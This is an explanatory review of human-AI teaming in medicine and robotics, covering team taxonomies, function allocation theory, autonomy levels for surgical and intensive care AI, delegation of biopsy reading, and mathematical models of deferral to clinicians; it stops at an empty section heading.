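# Safe human-AI teaming in clinical decision support and autonomous robots: models, evaluation and open problems

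## Human-AI teams in medicine and robotics: terms and types of team

A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that work interdependently towards a shared goal. In medicine, the AI may give advice only, or it may control a machine that acts on the patient or moves around the ward. In both cases, the patient's safety depends on how the people and the AI share the work.

Breast screening is an example of the advisory kind. A radiologist reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with software that marks suspicious areas or scores each image for the likelihood of cancer. The radiologist weighs the software's output against the image and decides whether to call the woman back for further tests.

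In the active-robot knee replacements studied in *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, the surgeon plans the size and position of the implant on a CT scan, opens the knee, fixes trackers to the thigh bone and shin bone, and checks that the real knee matches the virtual one. A robotic arm then mills the bone to that plan while the surgeon supervises and protects the soft tissue around the joint. ROBODOC, an older robot that entered patient care in 1992, also cuts without the surgeon guiding it by hand. According to *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty*, the surgeon must press its emergency stop button if something unexpected happens.

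Nurses and pharmacists work with simpler machines. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a hospital where pharmacy staff load infusions into a wheeled robot and choose a ward on its screen, and the robot drives there along a preset route. Such robots do not always save work. In *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant*, nurses had to fetch each item, load it into the robot and start the robot from a dashboard, and they told the researchers that carrying the item to the patient themselves was simpler.

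### Basic terms

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a diagnosis or treatment decision. Examples include the mammography software and an alert that a patient may have sepsis. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some decision support, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software is exempt. According to *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, one condition is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

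An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, acts physically, and chooses at least some of its actions without a person's command. ISO (2021) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. Autonomy comes in degrees. The milling robot cuts by itself, but follows a plan that the surgeon approved. Most "robotic surgery" involves less autonomy, since the surgeon steers the instruments throughout. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) rated robots cleared from 2015 to 2023 on a five-level scale. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, 86% were at this lowest level and 6% could carry out a task alone under a surgeon's oversight. Laser eye surgery, like bone milling, is an exception. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers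 then run a programmed sequence, according to *Surgery 4.0*.

Function allocation means deciding which tasks and authority to give to people and which to machines. Authority here is the power to carry out or stop an action, and responsibility is being answerable for its result. In the knee operation, the robot does the cutting, while the surgeon keeps control of the plan, the power to stop the cutting, and responsibility for the result.

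Reliance is the degree to which a person's decision follows the AI's advice. A radiologist who recalls every woman whose image the software marks, and nobody else, relies on it completely. Trust is the attitude behind that behaviour, but a tired doctor may follow software without trusting it much. Trust calibration is the fit between a person's trust and the AI's competence. If the software is good at finding small specks of calcium but poor at reading dense breast tissue, a radiologist whose trust is well calibrated will believe its marks on specks but doubt its reading of dense tissue. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information contradicts it, as when a radiologist notices a lump and dismisses it because the software did not mark it.

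Complementarity means that the team performs better than its best member, human or AI, would alone. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers and the software finds 85, with equally many false alarms. The team is complementary if together they find 90, but not if they find 83, which is more than the radiologist finds alone but fewer than the software does.

Cohesion is the bond that keeps team members committed to one another and to their shared task. It leads ward staff, for example, to cover for each other on a bad night. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, reserve the word "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration that also has this social bond. This definition is hard to meet, since few people would describe themselves as bonded to a program that marks X-rays. The questionnaires that measure cohesion were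 also first developed for groups of people.

Some researchers would rather drop the team metaphor. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it misleads users about what a machine can do, and prefers words such as "supertools" that make it clear the person is in control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI, keeps the team metaphor. It accepts that a soldier's gun, helmet and map are not team members, because they have no interdependent capabilities, but holds that a system with some autonomy and a real part in the task can be one. It adds that calling a system a teammate does not give it equal authority or responsibility. The two positions are close in practice, since both keep the human in charge.

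### Why safety belongs to the team

The harm an AI does depends on how people use it and whether they catch its errors, as well as on its accuracy. For example, one mammography program might miss 10 of every 100 cancers and another 30. Radiologists who look only at the images the first program marks will miss at least those 10. Radiologists who read every image themselves before consulting the second program might find 27 of the 30 cancers it missed. If they also never dismiss a cancer it marked, they will miss only three. Testing the programs without radiologists would therefore favour the first program, even though the team using it misses more cancers.

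However, catching errors takes effort, and people do not do it reliably. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found ten that reported miscalibrated trust or its harms. In some, clinicians accepted wrong recommendations. In others, they ignored good advice, or lost trust sharply after seeing the AI make an error even though its overall performance was within the expected range. Frequent false alarms added to the burden of review. Placing a clinician at the end of the process is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. The National Academies committee judged that a human-AI team will outperform its members only if the humans can understand and predict what the AI does, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time.

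In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, agreed ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The seventh focuses on the performance of the human-AI team, and the MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) builds on it. An international forum of device regulators issued its own final set of ten principles in January 2025, according to the FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*.

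### Five types of team

If safety is a property of the team, the type of team a study examined matters. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, searched three databases for experimental papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords and included 53 papers reporting 54 studies. They classified these using a scheme psychologists developed for human teams.

Four features separate the types. Interdependence is sequential when one member acts and then the other, reciprocal when two members go back and forth, and intensive when all members work together at once. Roles are functional when members cannot swap jobs and divisional when each could do every part. Leadership belongs to one designated member or is distributed among several. Communication runs up and down a hierarchy (a chain) or freely between all members (a star). Hughes and Habli also coded life span,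 meaning whether the team lasts or forms for a single job, but they often had to infer it from the task, so they used it only to describe the types.

| Type | Studies | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Communication | Usual life span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | 18 | one person, one AI | sequential | functional | designated | chain | long term (14 of 18) |
| Ad hoc Dependency | 11 | three or more | intensive | functional | distributed | star | single job (10 of 11) |
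| Ad hoc Forced Dependency | 6 | one person, one AI | reciprocal | functional | designated | chain | single job (5 of 6) |
| Paired Equanimity | 4 | one person, one AI | reciprocal | divisional | distributed | star | single job (4 of 4) |
| Group Equanimity | 3 | three or more | intensive | divisional | distributed | star | single job (2 of 3) |

The radiologist with the mammography software is a clear case of the AI Assistant type, because the human makes the decision after the software marks the images and could have done the task alone. A typical Ad hoc Dependency study put an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer on a simulated reconnaissance flight. In Ad hoc Forced Dependency, neither side can finish without the other, as in a cooking game where each player controls different steps. The surgeon and the milling robot almost fit this type, although a surgeon can cut the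 bone by hand. The two "equanimity" types come mostly from games and quizzes in which the person and the AI do the same job, such as scoring goals in the video game *Rocket League*.

Hughes and Habli conclude that findings may not carry over from one type of team to another. A lesson about sharing leadership in *Rocket League* has little bearing on a doctor who alone makes the final decision. They observe that a strict definition, under which the AI must have unique capabilities and people must see it as a teammate, would exclude 25 of the 54 studies, including every AI Assistant study.

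Only one study in the sample concerned healthcare, and it used a simulated intensive care unit. No study had pooled interdependence, in which members contribute separately without interacting. Delegation in medicine roughly fits this type, since an AI handles a defined subset of cases alone and people read the rest. Some of these gaps come from the search, which would miss any clinical study that did not use the phrase "human-AI team". A single author also did all the coding.

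### One clinician with advice is not a team of clinicians

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, tested how far the label "team" can mislead a reviewer. They chose 86 papers from a map of 419 titles and abstracts and read them in full, mainly to identify who the humans in each study were and how they related to one another and to the AI. Before the full reading, 74 papers looked like core evidence, meaning direct evidence about an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. Afterwards, they moved 36 of those 74 out of the core, reclassifying most of them as evidence about a mechanism or as background theory, and moved in 4 of the 12 papers that had looked marginal.

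A paper's vocabulary was a poor guide to how the people working with the AI were organized. Team-level terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" appeared in 14 of the 27 papers about one person and one AI, and in 20 of the 23 about several people working as peers. Titles and abstracts were also unreliable. Shi and colleagues gave two language models the papers' titles and any abstracts they could retrieve, in four runs total. All four runs agreed on how the people were organized in 59 papers, but in 20 of those their answer differed from the label based on the full text.

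Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. On a ward, a warning on one doctor's screen can change that doctor's mind, while the same warning on a shared monitor lets a nurse ask why nobody has acted on it. If a paper does not specify who saw the output, readers cannot tell which situation the study examined.

Shi and colleagues picked papers where they expected confusion, so their counts do not estimate how common it is in the field. The sorting also took judgement, and the figure of 36 could easily have come out somewhat different. Two coders overlapped on only 24 papers, and they agreed on the human arrangement in about half of the comparable cases before the lead researcher settled disagreements. The distinction itself holds, as two studies in the audit illustrate. In one, endoscopists judged videos of lesions with and without AI support. In the other, doctors and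 nurses in four-person teams treated simulated intensive care patients with an AI agent. The endoscopy study can support claims about how a clinician uses advice, but not about whether colleagues share information or speak up when they see a mistake, because no colleagues took part.

### Where the healthcare evidence is thick and thin

Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, and these lean heavily towards the endoscopy pattern. Of the 140, 88 cover diagnostic interpretation, 26 treatment decisions, 20 screening and triage, and 11 administration and documentation, with some studies counted twice. Among the diagnostic studies, 67 compared people alone with people using AI, and 42 of those had clinicians judge cases with and without it. This design, called a reader study, measures accuracy and reading time well.

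However, it often doesn't show whether the team achieved complementarity. Only 36 of those 67 comparisons also reported the AI's performance alone, which is needed to tell whether the team outperformed its best member. Strong and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity is uncommon.

About 86% of the 140 studies reported a benefit on the outcome their researchers had chosen. Strong and colleagues warn against reading this as an estimate of clinical effect, because the outcomes ranged from accuracy to user acceptance and most were short-term measures of a single task. Four of the 26 treatment studies used patient outcomes, such as asthma attacks or deaths. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 used self-reports and only six measured its calibration. Eleven studies focused on how hospitals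 put a system into service. Many papers discussed accountability and patient safety, but few tested them. Hardly any addressed the loss of skill that may follow years of working with AI.

Researchers also study these questions in other ways. Theories of function allocation and mathematical models describe how clinicians, software and robots could divide the work, and researchers use hazard analysis to look for ways a given division could fail. Controlled experiments show how individual clinicians respond to advice. Simulated wards, cohesion questionnaires and experiments with robots cover the rest of the team, though usually for only an hour or two and without real patients. Evidence of effects on patients comes from randomised trials in routine care, and from observation and incident reports on systems already in use.

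## Theories of how to divide work between people and machines

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared the abilities of people and machines. It listed people as better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement, and machines as better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks and calculating. Engineers nicknamed this the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". It suggests a simple method of function allocation, which is to give each task to whichever does it better.

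Some entries are out of date. Fitts assigned pattern recognition to people, for example, but software now scores mammograms. The method also compares performers one task at a time, and good performers do not always make a good team. *Beyond autonomy*, an article that favours AI teammates over autonomous AI doctors, describes a Stanford study in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.7% when researchers combined the individually best AI agents. The study combined AI agents only with each other, but people and machines also have to pass work back and forth. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, judged that engineers had made little progress in balancing roles between people and computers in the 60 years since they recognised the problem.

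### Levels of automation and four stages of a task

Fitts's list gives each task wholly to one side. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described ten levels of sharing work between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. The difference between levels 5 and 6 would matter a great deal on a ward, because if a doctor is called away before answering, a level 5 infusion pump leaves the dose alone, while a level 6 pump changes it.

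A single number can't show which parts of a task a machine does and which it leaves to people. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore proposed setting a separate level of automation for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The table applies these stages to a typical sepsis alert and to the bone-milling knee robot.

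| Stage | Sepsis alert | Bone-milling robot |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: software collects heart rate, temperature and blood results from the patient's record | Medium: trackers report where the bones are, but the surgeon attaches them |
| Analysing it | High: software turns the readings into a risk score | Medium: software matches the CT scan to the real knee, and the surgeon checks the match |
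| Deciding | Low: software warns, and the doctor decides whether to treat | Low: the surgeon chooses the implant's size and position |
| Acting | None: a nurse gives the antibiotics | High: the arm cuts the bone, and the surgeon can stop it |

The sepsis alert and the knee-surgery robot are nearly opposites, and they fail differently. Suppose nobody has entered a patient's latest temperature, so the sepsis score is too low and no alert appears. The doctor formally makes every treatment decision, but has no recommendation to question and may not think about sepsis at all. In the knee operation, the surgeon made the plan and knows what the robot should do, but if a tracker slips, the arm will cut in the wrong place and the surgeon has only moments to notice.

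### Automation changes the work that people do

Fitts's list and the levels of automation can both lead designers to think that a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest. Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized this idea in 2002. A person who hands over a task usually gets new ones, such as setting up the machine, watching it, interpreting its output and taking over when it fails. The nurses who used a robot to save themselves a walk faced this problem on a small scale, because they had to load and dispatch it.

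Lisanne Bainbridge had already described in 1983 how badly these new tasks can suit people. Designers automate what they know how to automate, which is mostly the routine work, and leave people the rare and difficult work. Between emergencies, people have to watch a machine that is nearly always right. They are poor at this, and Fitts himself suggested that machines should monitor people instead.

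Automation also adds work when people are already busy. An airliner's autopilot lowers the pilots' average workload, but a sudden change of route can force them to reprogram it while they answer the air traffic controller and look for new charts. Similarly, a pump that automatically adjusts a patient's blood pressure drug could run for hours without needing attention, then return control to the intensive care nurse just as the patient collapses.

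Clinicians expect something similar from "agentic" AI, meaning systems that start and coordinate several steps by themselves. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses thought such systems could take over much of the organising of care, but that people would then have to monitor them. One nurse would gladly hand over coordinating next steps but would still want to know what the system had done. These are predictions, so the interviews cannot show how much monitoring such systems would need.

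### Requirements for a workable division

If every division of work changes the work, designers cannot find the best division by comparing the abilities of people and machines. In *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett instead set out five requirements that any division should meet, based on a distinction between taskwork and teamwork. Taskwork is what the team must do however its members divide it. Teamwork is the coordination that a particular division creates, such as handovers, messages, waiting and checking.

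- **Each member can do each of its functions.** This includes doing them in unusual conditions. Feigh and Pritchett complain that designers often judge a machine only on the conditions they expect, a lower standard than they would apply to a colleague.
- **Each member can do all its functions together.** Someone who can do each job separately may still fail when several arrive at once, so averages of workload are a poor guide.
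- **The teamwork is reasonable.** If a division saves ten minutes of work and adds fifteen minutes of checking and messages, it has failed.
- **The division fits how the work unfolds.** Feigh and Pritchett give the example of a pilot who controls an aircraft's pitch while an automatic system controls its speed. Each affects the other, so the pilot has to keep correcting for what the machine does.
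- **Designers choose the division deliberately and early.** Once a company has built the machine and its screens, it will be tempted to repair a bad division with procedures and training.

Coherent roles help with the second requirement. Designers who automate whatever they can tend to leave people with scattered leftover tasks. In an intensive care unit, for example, software might set the insulin dose while the nurse sets the feeding rate. More food raises the patient's blood sugar and more insulin lowers it, so the nurse and the software could keep correcting each other, even though their tasks look separate. One of them should probably control both, or at least see what the other is about to do.

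Pritchett, So Young Kim and Feigh made such problems measurable in *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) by defining eight kinds of metric, including workload, the coherence of roles and mismatches between authority and responsibility. They calculated the metrics for a simulated airliner descending to land, and warned designers to consider them together because a change that improves one can worsen another.

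Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, starts from how team members depend on each other. For each task, the designer asks whether a member can do it alone, could do it more reliably with help, or cannot do it without help. The National Academies committee cited it as a method that focuses on interdependence, unlike simple function allocation.

The designer can use the answers to find where the machine needs observability, predictability and directability. Observability means others can see its state and what it is doing. Predictability means they can anticipate its actions well enough to plan their own. Directability means they can change what it does. The milling robot is predictable because it follows a plan that the surgeon approved, and a stop button makes it crudely directable. To be observable, it needs a display that shows the surgeon where the cutter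 is relative to the planned cut. A sepsis score that gives no reasons does worse, because a doctor who is free to ignore it still cannot see that the patient's temperature was missing from its inputs.

### When the machine acts and a person answers for it

Making the machine more capable does not solve the problem of responsibility. In 1985 Woods described what he called the responsibility-authority double-bind, in which a machine has the authority to act but a person remains responsible for the result. The person must either check the machine closely, which takes much of the effort the machine was meant to save, or trust it without good grounds. If that trust turns out to be misplaced, an investigation will probably blame the person.

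This mismatch is part of aviation law. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett points out that American rules make the pilot in command, even a remote one, legally responsible for the flight however much of it is automated. Similarly, the surgeon is responsible for the cuts that the milling robot makes.

Designers can find such mismatches before anything is built by recording who can perform each function, who may perform it and who is responsible for it. Martijn Ijtsma and a co-author do this in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human-Robot Coordination* (2025), which draws the team's work as a network and assigns each member competency, authority and responsibility for each function. If one member has authority over a function and another has responsibility for it, that function will need monitoring.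 *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) gives people the authority to override or shut down a robot, but notes that this interacts with safety functions the robot leads, such as switching itself into a safe mode. For example, if a surgical robot freezes by itself while holding tissue, the surgeon needs some way to make it let go.

Computer simulation can count the extra monitoring that a division of work creates. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, simulated three aircraft landing at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport with one air traffic controller. They tested 25 allocations, combining five ways of sharing authority between the cockpits and the ground with five ways of sharing responsibility. Whenever one party acted and another was responsible, the program added a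 monitoring action for the responsible party. Each party's total load, tasks plus monitoring, depended more on its responsibilities than on its authority.

That result follows partly from the model's assumption that a responsible controller either performs an action or monitors someone else performing it, and that each counts as one action. Real monitoring may take more or less effort than doing the job. Still, the logic applies to hospitals. If AI drafts every prescription and the doctor must answer for every one, the doctor checks prescriptions instead of writing them.

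How people supervise a robot can matter as much as who does what. Ijtsma, Pritchett, Feigh and Lanssie Ma simulated a spacecraft repair by two astronauts, three robots and mission control. In one run, an astronaut had to steer and watch a robot continuously while it replaced a panel. Other inspections had to wait, and the repair took 1 hour 26 minutes. In another run with the same division of tasks, the astronaut gave the robot commands and confirmed the results afterwards, and the repair took 1 hour 3 minutes. A third design, in which the robots and astronauts worked in parallel as much as possible, took 1 hour 11 minutes and needed the most handovers of tools and information.

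*Metrics for Human-Robot Team Design* (2022) proposed five measures of teamwork and applied them to spacecraft maintenance, where they revealed differences between teams that performance and efficiency alone had not shown. The simulation software, Work Models that Compute, is still in use. *Work Models that Compute* (Starr, Lightsey and Feigh, 2025) applies it to allocating functions in space mission control.

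The Schiphol study deliberately simulated pilots and controllers who acted immediately and never made mistakes. If a division of work overloads even operators who never err, training cannot fix it, and designers can reject it without putting anyone at risk. But because of this assumption, the simulation cannot predict how often a tired controller or nurse would miss a critical action.

### Levels for surgical robots and intensive care

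Designers and regulators still want a simple scale. For surgical and other medical robots, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy:

- **Level 0, no autonomy:** the robot follows the surgeon's movements.
- **Level 1, robot assistance:** the robot guides or steadies the instrument while the surgeon keeps continuous control.
- **Level 2, task autonomy:** the robot performs a task that the surgeon starts, such as a row of stitches.
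- **Level 3, conditional autonomy:** the robot proposes how to do the task, and the surgeon chooses or approves a plan.
- **Level 4, high autonomy:** the robot makes medical decisions while a qualified doctor supervises.
- **Level 5, full autonomy:** the robot performs the operation without a person.

People apply the scale inconsistently. A robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements belongs at level 0 on Yang and colleagues' definitions, but Lee and colleagues have no level 0, so they put such robots at level 1. The disagreement is larger for bone milling, which *Surgery 4.0* rates at level 4 because the machine removes bone as a programmed sequence once the surgeon has approved the plan. Yet the surgeon made the medical decisions, which would place it nearer level 2. The four stages describe the milling robot better than either level does, because they show that it has a lot of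 autonomy in acting and very little in deciding.

*Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2024) sorts intensive care tasks into four levels based on the work of Johnson and colleagues. At level 1, AI cannot significantly improve on what clinicians do. At level 2, AI helps but clinicians are always necessary. At level 3, AI could do the task alone but is more reliable with human input. At level 4, AI does the task and people step in only to fix problems. The researchers identified six core tasks by observing 30 morning shifts, then asked data scientists over three rounds which level suited each task and whether AI should do it at all.

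| Task | Level chosen | Agreement on level | Agreed that AI should be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 73% | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 90% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 90% | 92% |
| Making a diagnosis | 2 | 90% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90% | 0% |

Bienefeld and colleagues also interviewed 61 intensive care doctors and nurses, and report that the clinicians favoured the same broad pattern. The table should not carry much weight as a safety standard, because it records the opinions of an unclear number of people. The paper reports 19 data scientists, but in one round two of them made up 18.2%, which fits 11 respondents. One expert defended automatic monitoring by arguing that patients would not die if it sometimes failed, which is hard to accept in a unit where a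 missed alarm can be fatal.

Their rule for choosing a level is more useful. Clinicians should share a task with AI only if they can interpret, predict and control it, conditions close to the three properties in coactive design. If they cannot, the unit should consider full automation when the AI is at least as reliable as a person, and otherwise drop to level 1 or move accountability away from the clinician. Full automation can make sense even when nobody understands the machine, because a clinician who cannot judge its output is unlikely to catch its mistakes and will take the blame for them.

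### Delegating some cases to AI

The levels described so far apply to a whole task, but an AI may be reliable for some patients and not for others. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing one of three options for each case: the AI decides alone, the clinician decides alone, or the clinician decides using the AI's prediction and an explanation of it.

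Deferral algorithms, which the next section describes, mostly choose a path based on the AI's confidence in its own prediction. Jia and colleagues object that confidence is not enough, because neural networks are often confident when they are wrong and some decisions are too serious to leave to a machine however confident it is. They list six factors: the type of task, the clinical context, how critical the decision is, the AI's confidence, the AI's known failure modes, and the known failure modes of people. The team first asks whether the task suits delegation. Reading images usually does, but intensive care is less suitable because patients' conditions change by the hour. The team then specifies the input, the output and the patients for whom the AI is meant, and weighs the other five factors together.

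Their example is COBIx, an AI tool that reads digital slides of biopsies from the large bowel. A case would pass through these checks:

1. **History.** If the patient has had a transplant, a pathologist reads the slide, because the AI has not learned to recognise graft-versus-host disease, a rare complication.
2. **Slide quality.** Software rejects slides that are out of focus or folded, or that contain the wrong tissue or too little of it, and sends them to a pathologist.
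3. **Classification.** The AI labels the slide normal or puts it in one of four abnormal groups, according to whether it shows a growth and whether it is urgent. Even a small area of cancer makes the whole slide abnormal.
4. **Confidence.** Developers calibrate the AI's score so that, for example, it is right on 90% of the slides it scores at 0.9. Only slides above a chosen threshold count as confident.
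5. **Endoscopy.** If the AI is confident that the slide is normal, and the doctor who took the biopsy also saw nothing abnormal in the bowel, the AI issues the report. If the doctor did see something, a pathologist reviews the case.

The remaining cases all go to a pathologist. If the AI confidently classifies a slide as abnormal, the pathologist sees that classification, which also helps put urgent cases first. If the AI is uncertain, the pathologist reads the slide and may ask for the AI's prediction. If the slide is outside the AI's scope, the pathologist works alone.

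COBIx could save only a modest amount of work. Large-bowel biopsies make up about 10% of a laboratory's tissue requests, and 30–40% of them are normal, so COBIx could report at most 3–4% of requests on its own. Jia and colleagues add that these are likely to be the quickest cases to read, so the share of time saved would be even smaller.

Delegation would also change the mix of cases pathologists read. Suppose 35 of every 100 biopsies are normal and the AI reports 25 of those. Pathologists would read the other 75, of which only 10 (13%) are normal. Trainees would see fewer normal biopsies to learn from, and everyone may come to expect disease and diagnose too much of it.

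*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes sorting clinical work into four tiers. Doctors keep tier 0, which covers high-stakes judgements that are hard to verify or could cause irreversible harm. Drafting notes falls in tier 1, because a doctor can easily check a draft. People interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) were wary of using AI even for paperwork. One warned that if AI wrote patients' histories straight into permanent records without human oversight, then over enough cases it would make mistakes that severely affected people's lives. The two positions are compatible, because someone reads a draft, while an automatic entry may go unread. A biopsy report delegated to AI also goes unchecked, because no one who reads it looks at the slide.

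### Who catches an error in a delegated case?

When COBIx wrongly reports a biopsy as normal, no pathologist sees it. The safeguards before the report are the confidence threshold and the endoscopy check. The endoscopy check is the stronger idea because it uses evidence that the AI did not have. A tumour that the AI misses on the slide may have been obvious to the doctor during the endoscopy.

Checking the AI's result against the endoscopy report does not work for every disease, however. Microscopic colitis causes chronic watery diarrhoea, but the bowel usually looks normal through an endoscope, so doctors take a biopsy to detect it. If the AI misses the disease in the biopsy, the endoscopy report will usually be normal too, and the patient will receive a false all-clear. The designers could reduce this risk by having a pathologist read the biopsies of every patient with chronic diarrhoea,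 but the AI would then handle fewer cases.

After a report is issued, the safeguards are audit and follow-up. Suppose a laboratory delegates 3,000 biopsies a year and the AI is wrong on 1% of them, or 30 patients. If pathologists re-read a random 5%, or 150 biopsies, they can expect to find one or two of the errors. That might alert the laboratory to a problem with the AI, but it would leave 28 or 29 patients with the wrong report. Some would come back when their symptoms persisted, and a missed cancer might come to light only years later. Jia and colleagues call for new ways to follow patients up over the long term but don't specify how.

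Pathologists who read everything still miss things and may accept wrong answers from the AI. Jia and colleagues argue that asking clinicians to double-check the AI on every case adds to their work and can leave them unfairly liable for its errors. A compromise is to delegate only part of the reading to the AI. In one mammography trial, the AI chose whether one or two radiologists would read each image, so a human still read every image.

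The delegation criteria can show that a design gives patients with microscopic colitis no effective check, and a laboratory can correct that before it processes any slides. The 1% in the example above is invented, and the criteria cannot provide the real figure. That figure depends on how often the AI is confidently wrong and how often the endoscopist overlooks the same disease, so laboratories would have to measure both on their own patients.

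## Mathematical models of clinicians deciding with AI

A hospital that shares diagnosis between clinicians and an AI needs to know how accurate the resulting diagnoses will be. Mathematical models estimate this by treating the clinician and the AI as two judges with known error rates and comparing ways of combining their judgements.

### When a team can beat its best member

If accuracy (A) is the share of cases a judge gets right, a team achieves complementarity when

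A(team) > max[A(human), A(AI)]

It is not enough for a clinician with AI to outperform an unaided clinician. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that if the AI is more accurate than the clinician, the clinician could do this by copying it every time, but would then be unnecessary except for legal or ethical reasons.

Suppose a radiology department sees two types of case in equal numbers, with these accuracies:

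| Who decides | Type A | Type B | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| AI | 75% | 92% | 83.5% |
| The better judge for each type | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| The worse judge for each type | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |

The department can reach 91% if the radiologist decides every type A case and the AI every type B case. But someone has to tell the types apart. If each case goes to the right judge with probability r, the team's accuracy in per cent is

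91r + 72.5(1 − r)

The team's accuracy exceeds the AI's 83.5% only when r is above about 0.59. Tossing a coin for each case (r = 0.5) gives 81.75%, which is worse than the AI but better than the radiologist, so a department that compared the team only with unaided radiologists would see an improvement.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two conditions for complementarity. The judges must make different errors, and their confidence must track their accuracy. If the AI were better at both types in the example, the best policy would be to send it every case. If neither judge were less confident on its weak type, confidence would not help decide which of them to believe.

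Sorting by type does not achieve the highest possible accuracy, because within each type the radiologist is sometimes right where the AI is wrong, and vice versa. At least one of them is right in nearly 98% of cases if their errors within each type are independent, but in only 91% if their errors overlap as much as possible. The best accuracy a team could reach therefore depends on how much its members' errors overlap, as well as on how accurate each member is.

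### Deferral

A deferral rule passes a case from the AI to a person, or from a person to the AI, depending on who is more likely to be right. It grew out of an older idea, which C. K. Chow studied in 1957, of letting a program decline to answer when it is unsure. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that this ignores who gets the case next. For example, if a program is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment but the doctor is even worse, the program should answer despite its doubts. Their method, learning to defer, therefore trains the program on the decision-maker's past decisions as well as on the correct answers. They proved that it reduces to the older approach when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

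Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule. For a given case, let p(AI) be the probability that the AI's answer is right, p(human) the probability that the clinician's would be, and c the cost of the clinician's time, measured in errors. The AI's expected loss is 1 − p(AI), and the clinician's is 1 − p(human) + c. The AI should defer when the clinician's expected loss is no larger, which means when

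p(human) − c ≥ p(AI)

On type A cases the radiologist is 15 percentage points more accurate than the AI. If c is 0.05, the department gives 100 readings the same weight as five errors, and the AI should still defer to the radiologist on these cases. If c is above 0.15, the AI should keep every case, and the department's accuracy falls from 91% to 83.5%. Setting c means deciding how many errors the department will accept to save a radiologist's time, so it should not be left to the programmers.

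This version treats all errors alike, which makes little sense in cancer screening. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula lets designers give each kind of error its own weight. Suppose the AI estimates a 10% chance of cancer, and a missed cancer is weighted 20 times as heavily as a needless recall. Calling the image normal has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and recalling the woman has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The program should recall her despite the 90% chance that she is healthy.

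Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so a program has to estimate them from past cases that include the clinician's answer and the truth. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label that the program can choose. It spreads probability q over the possible diagnoses and the "defer" label, and training minimises

−log q(true diagnosis) − [1 if the clinician was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

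The first part of the training loss rewards the program for finding the right diagnosis, and the second rewards it for deferring only on cases that the clinician got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the rule that minimises this loss is also the best possible deferral rule, a guarantee that earlier training methods for choosing among several diagnoses lacked.

Training a model to diagnose and to defer at the same time can help when the model is simple. In Mozannar and Sontag's illustration, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, while a simple model trained on both groups fits neither. If the model learns to defer during training, it can fit the smaller group and pass the larger one to the expert. However, it may then be a poor fallback when no expert is available.

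### Deferral with real radiologists' readings

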